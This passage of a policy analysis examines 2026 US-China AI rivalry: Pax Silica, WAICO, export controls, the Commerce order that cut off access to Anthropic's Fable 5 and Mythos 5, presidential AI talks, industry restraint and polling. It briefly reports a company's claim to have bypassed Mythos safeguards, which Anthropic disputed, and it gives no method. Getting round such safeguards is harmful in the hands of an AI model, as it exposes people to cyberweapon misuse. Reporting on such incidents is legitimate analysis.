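Partners had different reasons for joining Pax Silica. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, described it at the Hudson Institute as an economic security coalition whose members' safety depends on their technological lead. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) mentions more reliable supply chains and new opportunities for European business. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which joined in January, are far from any likely conflict with China but have money to invest. Countries might want reliable suppliers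 and foreign investment even if China were not building AI.

In November, ten countries went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, which treats protecting AI supply chains as a shared task. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) presents it as a response to competition with China, although the declaration does not name China. The signatories included Japan, South Korea, India and the United Kingdom, but none of the partners that had joined in June. Their absence may not reflect weaker commitment, because the signing took place at a retreat for founders.

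The amount of money behind these promises is unclear. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the State Department announced plans in March to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much the department had spent or even set aside. The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. Applications closed on 20 August, but by mid-November Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmed recipient. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* notes that the partners had not yet announced any clear joint projects with companies.

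Even the full $250 million would be less than 3% of the sales ASML could lose under the MATCH Act. ASML's lost profits would be smaller than its lost sales, but the fund is still clearly too small to compensate allies for strict export controls. Tanner and colleagues also describe the fund as money repurposed from an earlier programme to support secure technology abroad. If so, rivalry may have changed what the United States spends its money on without increasing the total, much as players in nested games moved tokens from one pool to another.

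A separate programme promotes exports of American chips, models and other AI technology. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, want the government to use it as a tool of foreign policy instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. Because companies would make such deals for profit alone, the deals are not evidence of cooperation within the bloc.

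### The order that cut off allies

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The United States had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

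The order followed a warning from another company. An official told Axios that the company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on Mythos (*Scoop*, 2026). Rozenshtein says the company was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but he describes the safeguards as those on Fable. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the flaw could have helped someone operate a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the test had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about.

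The ban lasted less than three weeks. The government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 from 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

The order applied equally to allies and adversaries while it was in force. The European Union negotiated for weeks to use Mythos, then lost access days after Anthropic offered it. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios that the order showed decision makers no longer cared about the strategy behind the export programme (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

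Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* that the order encouraged allies to depend less on American AI. Henna Virkkunen, the EU official responsible for technological sovereignty, called the order "another wake-up call". Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013 when Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance programmes, and he says the distrust that followed lasted for years. The EU's highest court has twice struck down agreements on sending Europeans' data to the United States.

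Kerry also reports that about 46 countries were putting public money into about 135 AI projects of their own. Most of these projects must have started before the order, which was less than three weeks old when he wrote. The European Union signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June, while the order was in force. The cutoff may have made Europeans more eager for independence, but they still joined a partnership that required little of them.

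Rivalry helps explain the order, since Chatham House counts anxiety about China's access to advanced AI among the forces behind American policy. But here rivalry divided the bloc, because a government that fears leaks to its rival may shut out its friends as well. According to CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor*, China had reportedly gained access to Mythos despite the restrictions. At a G7 summit in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to new models. That would give allies a selfish reason to cooperate, as a leader in Heine and Riedl's contests does by giving loyal followers a larger share of the prize.

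### Safety work inside the American bloc

Rivalry gives a bloc only a weak reason to do safety work that also protects the other side. In the United States, opponents of AI safety testing even used the race with China as an argument against testing.

In the spring, President Trump was about to sign an order asking developers to give the government early access to their most powerful models. Lawfare, a legal publication, reports that he cancelled the signing hours beforehand after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders. The most prominent public objection was that reviews would slow American companies in the race with China. The version Trump signed on 2 June gave the government up to 30 days with a model instead of 90. Critics had also worried that a voluntary system would turn into compulsory licensing, so fear of China may not have been the main reason for the change.

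Fear of what American models could do pushed policy the other way. After Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of Mythos in April, the government became much more involved in decisions about releasing models. In late June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order against Anthropic showed other companies what could happen if they refused. If so, OpenAI's cooperation resembles that of players who contribute because their teammates can punish them.

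Some cooperation on safety began before these disputes. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to let the government test their models before release, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026. The June order, however, gave the lead to the Treasury and two security agencies, and only a consultative role to the standards agency that houses the government's testing centre.

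Working with allies became harder. An international network connects the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up to study and test models. Chatham House warns that restricting foreign access to American models also shuts out these institutes, which weakens the evidence countries would need in a shared crisis. In July, Kerry urged the administration to revive joint safety reviews through the network, which suggests that the network was doing few of them. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* in October that the administration still had not published its new rules for powerful models, so outsiders did not know whether developers could share those models with foreign governments.

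American companies also cooperate with each other. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies and agencies early access to Mythos so they could find and fix flaws in their software. Kerry reports that the project at first admitted only American participants. But fixing a browser also protects its users in China, so part of this work resembles a contribution to the global pool in a nested game. The participants also protected their own products, which they had good reason to do even without a Chinese rival.

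OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed in September to work together on safety after the government had restricted models from two of them, so they may have hoped that better safety work would prevent further intervention. Both national security and profit gave Anthropic reason to call for tighter export controls in July, and which matters more to it cannot be determined from its public position.

### China's partners and open models

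Most countries have little of the computing power that advanced AI requires. A United Nations scientific panel, cited by Tanner and colleagues, found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China about 15%, and all other countries together about 10%. These other countries therefore have reason to join whichever partnership offers them technology, whatever they think of the rivalry.

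China's main offer is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. No country had publicly joined until 16 July 2026, when 29 signed its founding agreement in Shanghai (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). They included Russia, Brazil, Cuba and ten African countries. By November WAICO had 38 founding members, according to the state news agency Xinhua (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). China was the first member to ratify the agreement, on 6 November according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

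| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | United States | China |
| Start | Declaration in December 2025 | Agreement signed in July 2026 |
| Size | 24 signatories after the June summit | 38 founding members by November |
| Commitment | Non-binding declaration | Agreement that governments ratify |
| Main purpose | Secure supplies of chips, minerals and other technology | Training and practical cooperation, especially for developing countries |
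| Progress by November 2026 | Five working groups proposed and a cargo system planned in Panama | First ratification, with the organisation still setting up its operations |

WAICO will have a council to make decisions and a secretariat to carry them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, links WAICO's launch to an offer of 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. If China pays for most of this, that would fit Olson and Zeckhauser's expectation that the largest member carries more than its share. But accepting such help shows little about what the smaller members would give up for China.

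Those members may want AI skills more than they want to oppose the United States. In the consultations before a United Nations meeting on AI in July, governments were the only group to rank building countries' capacity first, while most others ranked safety first. WAICO promises to make AI safe as well as beneficial, but the Chinese foreign ministry has emphasised practical cooperation and training. Pax Silica has similar priorities. At its June summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement that MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes as favouring growth over strict regulation.

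Rivalry matters more to some of WAICO's supporters in China. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises an analysis by a Chinese research institute that contrasts an open, inclusive path led by China with an American path of export controls and exclusive groups. China has a strategic reason to offer an alternative to American technology, and the June order made that alternative more attractive.

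Chinese developers contribute to this alternative by releasing open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can download and run. A government that has downloaded such a model need not worry that its developer will withdraw it, as Anthropic withdrew Fable. Chatham House notes that some countries prefer Chinese open-source models. But Americans can use them too, so releasing a model is closer to contributing to the global pool than to helping the Chinese bloc alone. Unlike a contribution to that pool, though, a release spreads risks as well as benefits, and a company may release a model simply to attract users.

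Cooperation between Chinese chipmakers and AI companies is just as hard to interpret. Export controls stop Chinese factories from buying the best foreign machines, which gives them a selfish reason to buy from local toolmakers. The MATCH Act's findings describe toolmakers in adversary countries as critical to those countries' efforts to overcome the controls. A factory that switches to a Chinese supplier may be acting out of loyalty, obeying the state, or buying the only machine it can get.

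At a United Nations summit in Geneva in July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology called on organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating AI models. If Western institutes took part, the results could improve safety in both blocs.

The blocs overlap. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). A government can benefit from both blocs as long as neither makes it choose.

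## The race and cooperation between the two blocs

President Trump and China's President Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and agreed to hold regular talks about AI, warn each other of serious incidents, and keep humans involved in major military decisions. Nothing they announced limits how fast either country develops AI, and the United States tightened its chip restrictions the week of the third meeting. In most intergroup games, players must choose between fighting and cooperating, but governments can do both at once, sometimes through the same officials.

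### What the two presidents agreed

The first meeting, in Beijing on 14 and 15 May, changed little. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) lists few major new deals and concludes that strategic competition continued as before. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compares the two governments' accounts and finds that Washington publicized deals and Beijing a doctrine. Both claimed to have achieved stability but meant different things by it.

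AI became more prominent in September, when Xi visited Washington. The two countries' trade negotiators had discussed it a few days earlier, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). On the last day of the visit, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Hours later, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents.

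The two governments published almost the same text. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. The Chinese version still called it AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

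| What they agreed | When | What they have not explained |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks on AI's risks and benefits | September | Whether the talks could lead to any limits |
| A channel for AI incidents | September | Which incidents count, who will staff the channel and what happens after a warning |
| Human involvement in major military operations | November | Which operations count as major and how the agreement will work |

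Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted gaps in the plans for the channel. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found the military agreement just as vague nine days after it.

Even a vague agreement could prevent a disaster. If criminals used a Chinese AI model to attack American banks, the US government might mistake this for an attack by the Chinese state and retaliate, unless China had already warned it that the model was being misused. But a warning also reveals a weakness, so a government that fears its rival has a reason to keep quiet. A channel for such warnings is therefore most useful if both governments want to avoid a conflict and mainly fear a misunderstanding, as in an assurance game. It does little to stop a race that each side would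 run anyway.

Sharing safety tests could do more, because better tests in one country could protect people in both. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. In September, though, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

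The United States is much less willing to accept rules that involve many countries. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, adds that the United States had asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, while Xi urged countries to keep trade and technology open (Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026), in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*). Xi also called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews (2026), in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*).

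China has shown more interest in global cooperation. It founded WAICO, and its research academy called for shared evaluation methods at the Geneva summit. But such appeals require China to give up less than a binding limit would, and the country that is behind has more to gain from open access to technology.

### New restrictions during the talks

The United States already banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent access to them in other countries. On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. Foreign data centres serving companies from China and certain other countries must now identify their users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

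Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The rule came into force on 19 November, the day the presidents met. Bessent's department, the Treasury, had helped write it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Treasury was therefore negotiating cooperation on AI risks while it worked on new restrictions.

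The rule also affects countries outside the rivalry. Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need licences for advanced chips because the United States considers those countries likely smuggling routes. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Part of the burden of restricting China therefore falls on foreign companies in countries that both blocs might want as partners.

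The administration might have issued the rule that week even without the summit, so the timing does not prove that the summit made the race worse. The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Congress was also considering tougher controls, and the House had already passed a bill on remote access.

China has also put pressure on American companies. In July, a person familiar with the talks told Axios that China had spent months adopting measures that created risks for these companies and tried to deter American national security actions (Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026)). Bessent also pressed China to meet its commitments on rare earths, which are metals used in electronics. These are American accounts, and Chinese officials could describe the same measures as a response to American controls.

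The trade dispute has eased somewhat. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that earlier meetings extended a trade truce until 10 January 2027 and produced a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods. Disputes over AI chips remained unresolved. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng that farm trade was easier to make progress on and could help build trust. Whether that trust would extend to AI is uncertain. In Cason, Lau and Mui's experiment, success in an easier game carried over to a harder one, but the groups did not restrict each other between the two games.

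American restrictions are now only one reason Chinese companies go without American chips. Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it can buy with a licence, because it was trying to develop its own. He thought Chinese chips were probably many years behind. If he is right, China is giving up computing power now to depend less on its rival later. The United States still has about five times China's share of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers, according to the UN panel's figures.

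### Restraint by AI companies

Some of the clearest restraint has come from the Chinese company Moonshot. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement.

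Unlike a promise to talk, this meant the company gave up some of its model's ability. It also protects potential victims in every country, including the United States. Moonshot may have had commercial reasons, since a reputation for helping hackers could drive away customers or lead to new restrictions.

Rivals might not see the change as restraint. An American official who compared the new model with the old one would see a Chinese system that has become far better at hacking. Small reductions failed as peace offers in Goren and Bornstein's experiment, perhaps for a similar reason. A developer could make its restraint easier to recognise by letting outsiders test the model with and without the change, but the unrestricted version would then need strong protection against theft.

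American developers have proposed industry-wide restraint. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text.

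Anthropic offered to work with OpenAI on the idea and published its own figures, but criticised the use of perplexity as the measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also warned that limiting perplexity would push developers to use more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. A model trained this way can become much better at writing software or planning an attack without becoming better at predicting ordinary text.

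The proposal would have to include Chinese developers eventually, but perhaps not at first. A limit on ability restrains only developers that are close to it. If the leading American companies reached the limit first, they could pause while Chinese companies kept improving models that were still below it, as under the pacing profile in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Once Chinese developers approached the limit, American companies would need some assurance that the Chinese developers would stop there too.

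Open-weight Chinese models could be easier to check than closed American ones, because outsiders can download them and measure how well they predict text without the developer's cooperation. Neither kind of check would reveal a more powerful model that a company was keeping secret.

### Both sides as defenders

American officials describe both their restrictions and the country's lead in AI as protection. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the remote-access rule, says it aims to stop companies from getting around existing controls and to keep sensitive technology from threatening national security. Bessent called American developers' technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks.

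China presents itself as defending open trade and access to technology. At the Shenzhen summit, Xi compared the Asia-Pacific economies to passengers in the same boat. Ng explains that China used its role as host to contrast its support for free trade with what it often calls protectionism and unilateralism. From this point of view, the chip controls are an attack on China's development, and building its own chips is a defence.

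Both descriptions can be sincere because the two sides start from different ideas of what is normal. If the United States is entitled to control technology developed by its companies, renting restricted chips through another country is an attempt to take something from it. But a ban deprives other countries of something if every country is entitled to buy technology on the open market.

American leaders do not always sound defensive, however. Pew Research Center (2026) quotes Trump as saying that the country is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. His predecessor, Joe Biden, emphasised keeping AI away from adversaries that could use it for cyberattacks or military purposes. Chinese officials have good reason to doubt claims that American restrictions are purely defensive if dominance is also a stated goal.

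Companies can use the same fear to argue for or against regulation. Anthropic used it in July to argue for export controls. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, on an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The article accepts that some people who warn about China are sincere, but argues that others want government contracts, investment returns or looser rules. It also suggests that the idea of a race may rest on misconceptions about China's aims.

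### What Americans would give up to stay ahead

Voters seem to care less about winning than their leaders do. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 43% of Americans said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54% to 34%).

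RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports stronger support for American leadership, which people rated in importance from 0 to 10. RAND also asks whether people want to beat China or just want their country to benefit from a promising technology. Someone who wants American leadership for the sake of jobs might be happy for both countries to develop AI more slowly.

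Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that when a poll made voters choose in April 2026, a majority wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes another poll in which guardrails were more popular than leading China in technology. The coalition of creative organisations that commissioned that poll campaigns for responsible AI use, so it had an interest in the result.

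These polls suggest that mentioning China does not eliminate support for regulation. They cannot show whether it reduces that support, because everyone answered the same question. To find out, researchers could ask voters whether they want stricter rules, after first describing a race with China to a random half of them. With the 1,741 voters Change Research surveyed in February, such an experiment could reliably detect a difference of about seven percentage points. Detecting a difference of three points would take nearly 9,000 people.

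Researchers have tested different ways of warning the public about an AI arms race between the United States and China. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an online chapter about one such survey experiment, concludes that these warnings need to explain the trade-offs between policies. Otherwise, people may support both a military build-up and cooperation without noticing that one could undermine the other.

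The same chapter warns that exaggerating China's abilities could increase tensions. Many Americans may already overestimate them. In the Pew survey, three times as many people thought China was ahead in developing AI as thought the United States was, although the strongest public models are American. Many others were unsure. If people support a faster race because they believe their country is losing, accurate information could change their minds. It could also make them complacent about China, or more confident that their country has time to be careful.

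People can want both American leadership and cooperation with China. The Star's *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals* (2026) describes a June 2025 poll by the Committee of 100, a civic group, in which most Americans surveyed favoured cooperating with China. The questions covered diplomacy and policy in general, so respondents might feel differently about sharing AI research.

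### Whether rivalry prevents a deal or makes one possible

The agreements so far may be modest because rivalry blocks anything more ambitious. Trump gave American leadership as his reason for avoiding new guardrails, which is direct evidence for this view. Concern about China was also the most prominent public argument against longer safety reviews in the spring. But the two governments still set up a channel for emergencies, perhaps because it weakens neither side's position in the race.

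Governments may also negotiate because each can hurt the other. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) concludes that Beijing wanted to gain time and prevent new tariffs and export controls. The threat of these restrictions may therefore have helped persuade China to negotiate. Goren and Bornstein similarly suggested that teams have more reason to make peace with opponents who can clearly fight back.

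A threat is useful in bargaining only if the other side can avoid it by making a concession. The United States imposed the remote-access rule just before the Shenzhen meeting, and neither government has said that China could have it lifted by accepting safety inspections or limits on its models. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new chip restrictions to test the truce. The evidence for bargaining would be much stronger if the United States relaxed a restriction in exchange for a Chinese safety commitment it could verify.

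Companies might also race for reasons that have little to do with either government. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete for customers, staff and investment, and would still do so if Chinese AI disappeared. Chinese developers compete with each other too. If commercial competition explains most of the race, better relations between Trump and Xi would not slow it much, but limits on every major company could.

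In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, reducing enmity between two countries' companies can lower the risk of disaster more when companies within each country have little enmity towards each other. Suppose each country has three equally placed companies, none of them knows anyone's capability, and capability can range from 0 to 1. If enmity within each country is 0.25, reducing enmity between the countries' companies from 0.75 to 0.25 cuts the risk from 70% to 33%. If enmity within each country is 0.75, the same reduction cuts the risk only from 78% to 63%.

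National and commercial rivalry are hard to separate because each can strengthen the other. Investors give companies money to beat domestic competitors, and the companies can ask for lighter rules by pointing to China. A government that fears China may also help its companies expand, which increases competition among them. One way to separate the two rivalries would be to see how developers respond when their position changes. If national rivalry matters most, American companies should become more willing to slow down when China falls further behind, even if their American competitors remain close.
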